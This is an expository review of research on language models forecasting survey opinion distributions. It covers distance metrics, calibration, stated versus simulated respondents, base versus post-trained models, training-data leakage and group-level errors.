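# Language models as forecasters of human and model opinion

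## What is predicted and how a prediction is scored

A large language model is a program trained on a vast collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Much of that text, such as poll reports and forum arguments, records what people think, so researchers have asked whether a model can forecast opinion by predicting the percentages a survey would find before anyone runs the survey. The practical motive is that surveys have become expensive as fewer people respond to them, a problem that *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes for US political polling. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers could use a model to pilot a questionnaire or decide which groups to sample more heavily,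 and still survey real people afterwards.

Much of this work reuses OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults, and compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the public and 60 demographic groups.

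### People, other models and the model itself

A model could forecast how Germans would divide on whether cities should ban private cars from their centres, how a rival company's model would answer that question, or how it would answer the question itself in a fresh conversation. The forecast about Germans is checked against a survey. The forecast about the rival model is checked by putting the question to that model, usually many times, because a model draws its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. Forecasting another model's answers is called cross-prediction. In self-prediction, a model forecasts its own answer without giving that answer first. Much of the interest in self-prediction is in whether the model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an equally informed outside model lacks.

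Whether to support a car ban is a contested question, meaning that informed people disagree about it and there is no agreed correct answer. Santurkar and colleagues point out that there is therefore no correct answer to steer a model towards, and that the comparison should be between distributions of answers. If 52% of a population favour the ban and 48% oppose it, the prediction "they favour it" correctly names the majority, but it would be just as true of a population that split 95 to 5.

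Suh and colleagues object to scoring only the top answer for a related reason, which is that such a score does not measure how far off a wrong forecast is. In their example, a survey asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man, and the most common reply is "somewhat likely". A forecast of "very likely" is one step off and a forecast of "very unlikely" is two steps off, but a top-answer score counts both simply as misses. The argument also applies when the target is a model, since a model that answers "yes" in six fresh conversations out of ten has no single answer to forecast.

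### Getting a distribution out of a model

The way to extract a distribution depends partly on the kind of model. A base model only continues text, so when given the opening of an interview, it writes more of the interview. Developers then train it further on examples of followed instructions and on human ratings of its replies until it behaves as an assistant. Most people use this second kind, called a post-trained model. Researchers can obtain percentages from either kind in three ways.

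The oldest method takes the predicted distribution of answers from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. The researcher presents the question with lettered options, ends the prompt where the answer letter should come, and records the probability of each letter. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 how much legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, using a prompt that cast it as a Democrat. The log probabilities for the four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the token-probability distribution, which here is about 55%, 45% and almost 0% for each of the other two. The method needs only one query, but it requires the developer to expose the probabilities, and a letter's probability depends partly on its place in the list.

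Another approach uses the model to produce many simulated respondents. The researcher asks for one person's answer, repeats the request many times and counts the results. This is also called silicon sampling or emulation. Gong and colleagues put 84 questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, twenty times for each of twenty demographic groups, for a total of 33,600 queries. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 free-text answers per question and had a second model sort them into the survey's categories. They gave base models a fragment of an interview in which the participant had just described themselves as, say, a Democrat, and left the next question unanswered. Post-trained models were simply told to answer as a person with that attribute.

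The last approach is to ask the model for the percentages directly. A post-trained model gets the question, the options, the name of the group and a request for whole-number percentages that sum to 100. A base model gets an unfinished sentence that introduces an estimated distribution and stops where the first number belongs. The answer is a stated distribution, which papers also call a verbalized distribution, a direct distribution or an estimate.

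These methods can disagree even when the prompt contains the answer. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model to simulate a biased coin and gave it the probability of heads. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the given probability. Its stated percentages were much closer, as was a sequence of 30 simulated flips written in a single response. For post-trained models, the stated distribution has usually been the closest to real surveys as well, and benchmarks now often use stated distributions for post-trained models and token probabilities for base models.

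The distribution a model states for a group may be a poor guide, though, to how the model answers as a member of that group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) gave three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B) questions from the World Values Survey, with data from 66 countries and regions, and told the models which country to simulate. On average across the models, the most common answer in the stated distribution differed from the answer letter with the highest token probability on 37% of the questions.

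### Measuring the distance

Let $P_i$ be the share of people who choose answer $i$ out of $K$ answers, and $Q_i$ the share that the forecast gives to it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|P_i-Q_i|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) interprets it as the smallest share of probability that must be reassigned to make the forecast match the true distribution. A distance of 0.05 means that the forecast assigns five people in every hundred to the wrong answer.

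Total variation takes no account of how wrong that place is. Santurkar and colleagues give the case in which everybody answers "a great deal". A forecast of 100% "a fair amount" and a forecast of 100% "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, though "a fair amount" is plainly nearer. For ordered answers they prefer the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it travels. With one step between neighbouring answers, it equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

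$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}(P_j-Q_j)\right|$$

In the gun example, "a fair amount" now has a distance of 1 and "not at all" a distance of 3. Some papers, including those of Santurkar and Liu, divide the result by $K-1$ so that it cannot exceed 1. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not, so Wasserstein figures from different papers are often not comparable as printed. The measure also assumes that the steps are equal in size. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution about this assumption, since the gap between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" need not equal the gap between "not too much" and "not at all". For answers with no order, such as a list of parties, total variation is the better choice.

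Entropy describes a single distribution, and measures how spread out it is:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(P)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_i\log_2 P_i$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees. With four answers it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each attracts a quarter of the people.

Now suppose that people divide 40/30/20/10 over four ordered answers, and compare three forecasts.

| | Shares (%) | Total variation | Wasserstein | Entropy (bits) |
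|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40/30/20/10 | – | – | 1.85 |
| Stated distribution | 45/30/15/10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| Simulated respondents | 90/10/0/0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Even split | 25/25/25/25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The stated distribution has five points too many on the top answer and five too few on the third, so its total variation is half of 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.05. Those five points must move two steps to match the people's answers, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The simulated respondents differ from the people by 50, 20, 20 and 10 points on the four answers, which gives a total variation of 0.50. Their running totals over the first three answers are 90, 100 and 100, against 40, 70 and 90 for the people. The gaps of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.90.

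The simulated respondents pick the right top answer but still score worse than the even split, which contains no information about the population. This isn't specific to the 90/10 figures, since a forecast that put everyone on the correct top answer would have a total variation distance of 0.60, three times that of the even split.

### What it means for a forecast to be calibrated

Calibration usually concerns answers that are right or wrong. Under the standard definition, given by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ should be correct. A forecaster can easily meet this standard without showing which answers to trust, for example by always reporting 70% and being right 70% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and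 the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), does penalize this. That forecaster would score 0.21, while one that was certain and always right would score 0. Both measures apply directly when a model forecasts a single reply, its own or another model's, because the forecast can be checked against the actual reply.

On a contested question, the only available "correct answer" is the majority's, and scoring against it can rank a perfect forecaster of human opinion below an imperfect one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an imaginary forecaster that reproduces the human shares exactly. In the example above, it would give 40% to the top answer. That answer is by definition the majority's choice, so the forecaster is counted as right every time with only 40% confidence, and it scores as badly underconfident on the usual measure.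 On a dataset in which 100 people had judged how pairs of sentences relate, the perfect forecaster had a calibration error of 0.25, against 0.14 for RoBERTa, a small language model of that period. Flattening RoBERTa's probabilities, the usual remedy for overconfidence, cut its calibration error to 0.03 but reduced its average total variation distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

For opinion forecasts the word calibration has at least three other meanings, and a forecast can succeed on one and fail on another.

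The most demanding form of calibration requires predicted shares to match observed shares on each question. Baan and colleagues measure the gap between them with total variation distance. Averaging the shares over questions before comparing them would badly weaken the test. On four-option questions, the average share per option is 25% whatever people think, so a forecaster that always predicts an even split would be perfectly calibrated on average even though its forecasts are useless for individual questions.

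Calibration can also mean that the forecast's spread matches the real one, so that the forecast concentrates on few answers where people agree and spreads out where they are divided. Baan and colleagues take the difference between the entropies of the forecast and the real distribution, and *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) applies their measures to opinion questions. Gong and colleagues compare standard deviations instead and score errors in the average answer separately, which is useful because a forecast can get the average right and the spread wrong. If everyone in the forecast chose the second answer, its average would match that of the 40/30/20/10 population, but its spread would be zero. Conversely, a forecast of 10/20/30/40 has the right entropy but reverses the direction of opinion. Errors of spread are common in practice. In *How well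 synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to make some answers look nearly universal.

The remaining meaning concerns the margin of error: a forecast's 95% interval should contain the true figure about 95% of the time. This is easy to get wrong with simulated respondents. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 40% would say yes and a model whose simulated respondents say yes 60% of the time. With about six simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18, it has narrowed around 60% enough to exclude the true 40%, and adding more answers makes the wrong figure look more precise.

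Their remedy is to take questions with known human results, find how many simulated answers they can use before the intervals miss those results too often, and use that number on new questions. After a correction for how much they widen the intervals, the number indicates how many real respondents would be as informative as the model. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the eight they tried, it was about 58 on OpinionQA. A random poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. For predicting how pupils would do on mathematics questions, the figure was around 20 or lower for all eight models. The method assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is least safe for a new controversy, where a forecast would be most useful. However, Gong and colleagues found that they could partly predict the size of the error in GPT-4o-mini's stated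 distributions from the group and the question alone.

### What a good score would be

A distance of 0.20 means little until one knows what an uninformed forecaster would have scored. The even split is the usual minimum. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark of 20 datasets of human choices and opinions, build it into their score. With $U$ for the even split,

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

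so that 100 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than the even split. (In practice they average the denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero for a population that really did divide evenly.) In the worked example the stated distribution would score 75 and the simulated respondents −150. The best of 45 models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models fell below zero.

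The even split is harder to beat for some populations than for others. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, from a 2019 Pew survey, its total variation distance was 0.343 for very liberal Americans and 0.235 for very conservative ones. A forecast with an error of 0.29 would therefore beat it for the liberals but not for the conservatives. Raw scores can mislead for the same reason. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched the stated distributions of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which in this test was not told to simulate any country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly, so the model's flat percentages matched them well.

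A forecast that beats the even split contains some information, but its usefulness depends on what else is available, which is often an earlier poll. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. In predicting the margin between the two parties, the synthetic polls had a root mean square error of 8.3 points, and the polling averages had one of 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but this comparison is the right one for anyone deciding whether to pay for a poll.

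Model predictions can also be compared with human guesses. People misjudge how common other people's views are, and a model might be useful simply by misjudging them less. Meister and colleagues recruited crowd workers to estimate the same distributions as the models, from the same prompts, with four estimates per question. They left out their international questions because they could not expect Western annotators to know opinion in other countries. That is sensible, but it leaves no human baseline for the populations on which a model's help might matter most.

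No forecast can reliably score zero, because the survey is itself an estimate. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a June 2026 survey reports a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points for 3,488 respondents. Estimates for subgroups are noisier because they have fewer respondents. For a population that divides 40/30/20/10, the average total variation distance between a simple random sample of $n$ people and the population is roughly $0.66/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.01 for 3,500 people, 0.07 for 100 and 0.12 for 30. Meister and colleagues obtained nearly the same figure on their own data, where 30 draws from the true distribution gave an average error of 0.115. Even a perfect forecast would therefore usually score worse against a subgroup of 100 respondents than the 0.05 of the stated distribution in the table.

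For OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues estimate that the Wasserstein distance from the survey results is 0.178 for an even split across the answers and 0.031 for a fresh sample of the survey's own respondents, which is the human floor. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, reached 0.138 when they prompted it with a description of the group in question-and-answer form. That is a little over a quarter of the way from the even split to the human floor. The floor is much easier to lower for forecasts about models, since a researcher can ask a model the same question ten thousand times.

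## Stated estimates compared with simulated respondents

Researchers can use archived surveys to compare forecasting methods by putting an old question to a model in several ways and checking each forecast against people's actual answers. Accuracy depends heavily on the method. The same model can come fairly close to a survey's results when it states percentages, yet do worse than an even split across the answer options when it simulates respondents one at a time.

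### Early studies and the near-uniform artefact

Researchers used language models to simulate respondents before they asked the models for stated estimates. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model could stand in for particular groups of people in social research. They simulated real participants in US election surveys by giving OpenAI's GPT-3 a short description of each one, then compared the model's answers with the participants' own. The descriptions differed, so some of the spread in the model's answers came from them. Many later studies instead gave every simulated member of a group the same one-line label.

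Santurkar and colleagues extended the test from votes to opinions on many subjects, and read the answers from token probabilities. Their alignment score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match. When the prompt named no group, all nine models resembled the US public less than any of the 60 demographic groups did. On most topics, the gap between a model and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match with that group modestly. Some post-trained models also lost almost all variety in their answers, with approval of Joe Biden above 99%.

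It was unclear whether such scores measured opinion at all. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions concerned facts such as sex, income and health insurance, for which the census provides precise population shares. Every model favoured whichever answer was labelled A. In one illustration, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. It assigns 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B when "yes" is option A, and 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B when "no" is option A. Rescaling each pair to sum to 1 and averaging the two orders gives about 52% for "yes", although very few people give birth in any one year.

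When the researchers averaged over answer orders in this way, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model whose answers are spread evenly across the options will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern among the populations of US states and in opinion data from Pew and the World Values Survey. It offers an explanation for some earlier findings. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic, and that all models matched widowed people and the over-65s poorly.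 In the Pew data, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers in their demographic categories, and the poorly matched groups had the least. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whose writing went into the training data.

This result discredits one way of reading answers from a model. Another method might still extract usable information about opinion from the model.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

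Meister and colleagues tested that possibility by holding the questions fixed and changing how the model expressed its answer. They used five models available in 2024 and three sets of questions:

- 100 disputed questions from OpinionQA, with the answers of six US groups (Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black and white respondents).
- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey questions, chosen because countries disagreed about them.
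- A new set in which 346 people rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read books from a list of 235.

The last set tested tastes that are only loosely tied to politics. Some prompts named only the group, while others also gave the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions.

Each model gave its forecast both as stated percentages and as a string of 30 answer letters in a single reply, meant to look like 30 draws from the group. The string method resembles simulating respondents but uses one conversation instead of 30. Where possible, the researchers also recorded token probabilities. The average total variation distances were as follows, compared with 0.363 for an even split.

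| Model | Stated distribution | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All five models did best with stated percentages. Token probabilities did worse than an even split for all three models that had them, largely because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Flattening the probabilities cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, so they contained information about the group but badly exaggerated it. Flattening barely helped Llama 3, and its error fell only to 0.469.

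Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They express it as the percentage increase in error when the model produces samples instead of stating percentages, and it ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Opus. Some of this is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. If independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, 30 fair draws from GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated distribution would have an error of about 0.31, almost exactly that of the model's own 30 letters. The same calculation for Opus gives about 0.25, well below its actual 0.325. So the gap looks real for Opus and Llama 3, but may be mostly noise for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

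Meister and colleagues' crowd workers had an average error of 0.250 on the OpinionQA and book questions. The models' stated distributions had average errors of 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meister and colleagues consider this unimpressive, because nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other. That is a good argument against replacing a survey with GPT-4. It is weaker for someone who has no survey and would otherwise guess, since GPT-4's error was 18% lower than the crowd workers'.

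Both people and models predicted a group's answers more accurately when the prompt included even a little data on the group's real answer distributions for similar questions, rather than only the group's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only exception.

### Simulated respondents in separate conversations

A model writing a string of 30 letters can adjust the mix based on its earlier letters, which it can't do in 30 separate interviews. Gong and colleagues ran separate interviews, using 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They formed twenty groups by combining five ideological labels with two genders and two racial categories. For each of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, they compared twenty separate answers from GPT-4o-mini with one stated distribution. The model also wrote a short justification for each of the separate answers.

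The stated distribution was closer to the human one in 1,299 cases (77.3%), and its rescaled Wasserstein distance was 0.107 lower on average. Its average answer was also closer to the human average in 72.7% of cases, so a better spread doesn't fully explain its advantage.

The methods still differed most in spread. The stated distributions had standard deviations that were on average 0.042 too high, making groups look slightly more divided than they were. The simulated respondents' standard deviations were on average 0.423 too low, an error ten times as large. In many cases all twenty simulated respondents gave the same answer. This was not a problem when the real group was nearly unanimous, and in some of those cases the simulated respondents were more accurate than the stated distribution.

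Gong and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how poor a forecast would be from the group, the prompt format and a numerical representation of the question's wording. They then tested it on held-out questions. For stated distributions, the regression explained 53% of the variation in overall distance and 69% of the variation in the error in spread. For simulated respondents, it did worse than assuming the average error every time.

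They suggest that a pollster could use this to rely on the model where the expected error is low and interview people where it is high. The suggestion is reasonable, but the regression explained only 27% of the variation in the error of the average answer, and the average answer is often what a pollster most wants to know. The regression also has to be fitted to human results on other questions, and the evidence comes from one small model and one survey.

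The spread may have been missing because every simulated member of a group received the same description, so their answers could differ only through chance in the choice of words. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) returned to the older design of giving the model a separate profile for each real respondent. It compared eight ways of obtaining an answer, using ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and four surveys from the United States and Germany, and generated 32 million simulated answers in total.

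Stated percentages again matched subgroups best overall. This time the model gave percentages for each individual, and the researchers averaged them. But single answers now often matched almost as well. For votes in the 2025 German election, asking for one choice per person reduced the total variation distance by 0.287 compared with reading token probabilities, and asking for percentages reduced it by 0.296. For the 2017 election, the reductions were 0.165 and 0.219. For the 2016 US election, neither method differed significantly from token probabilities. Detailed profiles therefore seem to restore much of the variety that is lost when the model gets only a group label, at least for votes. Having the model reason at length before answering did not consistently help.

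*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. It tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by having them predict individuals' behaviour and then adding up the predictions. General-purpose models tended to understate how much people differ, although they predicted the average more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data. The tests used economic games and personality questionnaires, so they provide only indirect evidence about contested questions.

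### Base models and post-trained models

The studies so far mostly asked post-trained models to play the respondents. Grief-Albert and colleagues noticed that encouraging results about simulated respondents tended to come from base models and discouraging ones from post-trained models, and they suspected that this explained why the literature disagreed. They gave three base models and their post-trained versions the same 59 economic questions from Pew. Each model forecast the answers of the whole public and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average total variation distance over these seven populations.

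| Model | Stated distribution | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | – |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The base models had lower error than their post-trained versions when simulating respondents, in every pair and for every population. All three post-trained models did considerably worse than an even split. When the models stated distributions instead, the post-trained version did better in two of the three pairs, and the small Olmo pair was nearly tied. Olmo-3.1-32B shows the contrast most clearly, with an error of 0.185 when it stated percentages and 0.427 when it simulated respondents.

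On total variation distance, the base models beat the even split in only 11 of 21 combinations of model and population. On Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, because their misplaced answers were usually next to the right ones. All three base models also did better on Wasserstein distance as simulated respondents than when they stated percentages, so the usual advantage of stated distributions does not carry over to base models.

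Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from early 2026, had the lowest error, at 0.142. That is a little over half the error from predicting an even split on these questions. The researchers tested it only with stated distributions. Developers do not release the base versions of their leading models, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the same trade-off holds for those models.

Grief-Albert and colleagues use the persona selection model, a theory from researchers at Anthropic, to explain why further training would improve stated estimates but worsen forecasts from simulated respondents. On this account, a base model can continue text in the voice of any of the many characters in its training data, and post-training narrows it to one of them, a helpful assistant. When asked to answer as a Republican, the post-trained model then produces an assistant's impression of a Republican, and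 a hundred such impressions sound much alike. When asked for percentages, it treats the request as a factual question and draws on what the training text contains about Republicans.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that post-training just makes a model's output less varied, with no persona involved. The existing evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Two replies from a post-trained model shared 8 to 14 times as much two-word phrasing as two replies from its base version, even though the researchers had turned up the post-trained models' randomness. Either explanation would account for this. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups, which could reflect stereotyped characters or just a loss of variety. If one group divides 55 to 45 and another 45 to 55, a model that always gives each group's leading answer turns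 a ten-point difference into a 100-point one. The researchers propose finding the stage of training at which the variety disappears, and checking whether answers for different groups pass through the same internal representations.

The improvement in stated distributions is harder to explain with the simpler account, since less varied output does not obviously produce better percentages. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from post-training, which includes many tasks where the model must fill in a prescribed format, because a request for percentages resembles those tasks.

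The second model, which sorted the free-text replies, is a weak point of the comparison. It agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200, and it could not classify between 13% and 21% of the base models' replies. If the discarded replies differed systematically from the rest, the base models' scores would shift. However, a separate test on Qwen3 models also favoured the base versions at every size, and it used the probabilities of the answer letters, so it needed no sorting.

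### The leading answer and the case of Mongolia

The stated and token-probability distributions had different leading answers on an average of 37% of the questions that Liu and colleagues used. Someone who used the leading answer in a country's stated percentages to predict what the model would say when told to play a citizen of that country would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time.

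The stated distributions had clearly better alignment scores (0.843 to 0.875) than the token probabilities (0.765 to 0.804). The two methods were about equally good at picking the leading human answer or one close to it, but they differed in spread. On a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split, the entropy of the human answers averaged 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding, from a different model and survey, that stated distributions were slightly too flat and single answers far too concentrated.

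When a model's forecasts are slightly flat, countries whose opinions are more evenly split tend to get higher alignment scores, an artefact that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found in token probabilities. For example, Mongolia ranked second among countries for OLMo-3.1-32B, with an alignment score of 0.888, just behind the United States at 0.892. An even split across the answers already scores 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States, though Liu and colleagues do not rule out that the model's percentages actually resemble Mongolian opinion.

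The two countries differ in how much the model improves on the even split. Its percentages remove 18% of the even split's error for Mongolia and 46% for the United States. For Myanmar, near the bottom of the ranking at 0.767, they remove 7%. The raw score depends both on how informative the forecast is about a country and on how evenly opinion there is divided, so it cannot show that a model represents Mongolians better than Germans. Mongolia also ranked unusually high with this model. With the other five models in the study, its rank ranged from eighth to 26th.

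Liu and colleagues propose reducing the mismatch by mixing the stated and token-probability distributions, with weights that mostly preserve the token probabilities' leading answer. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture agreed with that leading answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated distributions alone. Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo-3.1-32B. However, the average total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338, so the mixture is a worse forecast of the population. It may still be worth using for someone who wants one distribution to describe both a population and the model that imitates it.

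### What archived surveys cannot show

All these comparisons use results that existed before the test, and in many cases before the model. Pollsters publish their findings and journalists report them, so a model's training data may include the answers. Gong and colleagues used Cooperative Election Study data released in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. They think the training data is unlikely to have contained results broken down by their twenty groups, but they cannot rule this out because OpenAI does not disclose what it used.

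Leakage would inflate scores more for stated estimates than for simulated respondents. A model that has read that 52% of Democrats favour a policy can repeat the figure when a researcher asks for percentages, but the figure helps less directly when the model plays one Democrat. Leakage could therefore explain part of the advantage that these studies report for stated distributions, and comparing methods on the same archived questions does not remove this bias.

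Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election to check for the effect of leaked results, and theirs is the best such check in this group of studies. The Llama 3 models and OLMo's training data were public before the survey began, and the Qwen models appeared shortly afterwards. Stated percentages still did far better than token probabilities for this election, so leaked results cannot fully explain the difference. But single answers did almost as well as stated percentages, so the size of the remaining advantage is uncertain.

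Another check looks for memorised questions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on how characteristics are distributed in populations, compared how predictable each question's wording was to a model with how well the model scored on it. If a model had memorised a question with its answer, the wording should be unusually predictable and the score unusually high. Tests on Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 found no sign of this. The method can detect memorisation of a benchmark's exact text, but not of a newspaper article that reports the same percentages in other words.

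The age of a survey can also lower a model's score. Grief-Albert and colleagues used Pew questions from September 2019, but their models were trained on text that runs to 2024 or 2025. If opinion changed in between, a model that correctly described the later public would score worse. A score on an archived survey may therefore be too high because of leakage or too low because of the survey's date, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

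Researchers who already have the answers can also try many prompts and report the one that works, but a pollster with a new question has no answers to guide that choice. In the German surveys, Ahnert and colleagues found that the choice of model, method and settings could change the score for predicting individual votes by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, even among the combinations that beat their simple baseline.

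Finally, people have had years to write about archived survey questions, so the training text contains much more about them than about a new controversy. To measure accuracy on new controversies, researchers have to record a model's forecast before the survey takes place.

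## Errors by group, country and degree of disagreement

Archived surveys may make a model look more accurate than it would be on a new question, but they cover enough populations and subjects to show where its errors are largest. Hu and colleagues' SimBench benchmark has the widest coverage, with participants from more than 130 countries.

### What the SimBench scores cover

SimBench's 20 datasets include political surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. In 7,167 test cases, a model forecasts how a dataset's participants as a whole answered. In another 6,343, it forecasts the answers of participants who share one attribute, such as an age range or a religion.

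Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, 40.8 out of 100, but its results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Pew surveys of US adults | 67.2 |
| Afrobarometer | Surveys in African countries | 47.8 |
| European Social Survey | Surveys in European countries | 44.5 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Cross-national surveys | 44.1 |
| International Social Survey Programme | Cross-national surveys | 42.2 |
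| Latinobarómetro | Surveys in Latin America | 19.6 |
| Choices13k | Choices between gambles | 5.5 |
| OSPsychMACH | Questionnaire on Machiavellian traits | −9.2 |
| Jester | Ratings of jokes | −19.2 |
| Moral Machine | Moral dilemmas | −38.2 |

The surveys differ in both their questions and their populations, so country alone doesn't explain the gap between the United States and Latin America. Still, the overall score is a poor guide to how the model would do on a political survey in either place.

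Forecasting skill seems to depend mostly on what a model knows. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5.

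Hu and colleagues first posted these results in October 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading models. The link with general knowledge suggests that newer models would score higher, but we can't estimate by how much from a correlation among eight older models. By the same formula, Claude Opus 4.6's results on Pew's economic questions, described in the previous section, would score about 48. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, but we can't use the two scores to judge whether models have improved because the questions and populations were different.

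Forecasts for particular groups were less accurate than forecasts for the general population on the same questions. The five best models' scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when groups were defined by religiosity, 5.0 by politics, 1.5 by age and 1.2 by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drops are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

### Too little variety within groups

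Language models make errors about groups partly because simulated respondents vary too little. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of this with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. The researchers described to the model the demographics and politics of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, and had it answer as each person about 30 times. In each answer, the model rated from 0 to 100 how warmly the person felt towards groups such as Muslims, Christians and the two main parties.

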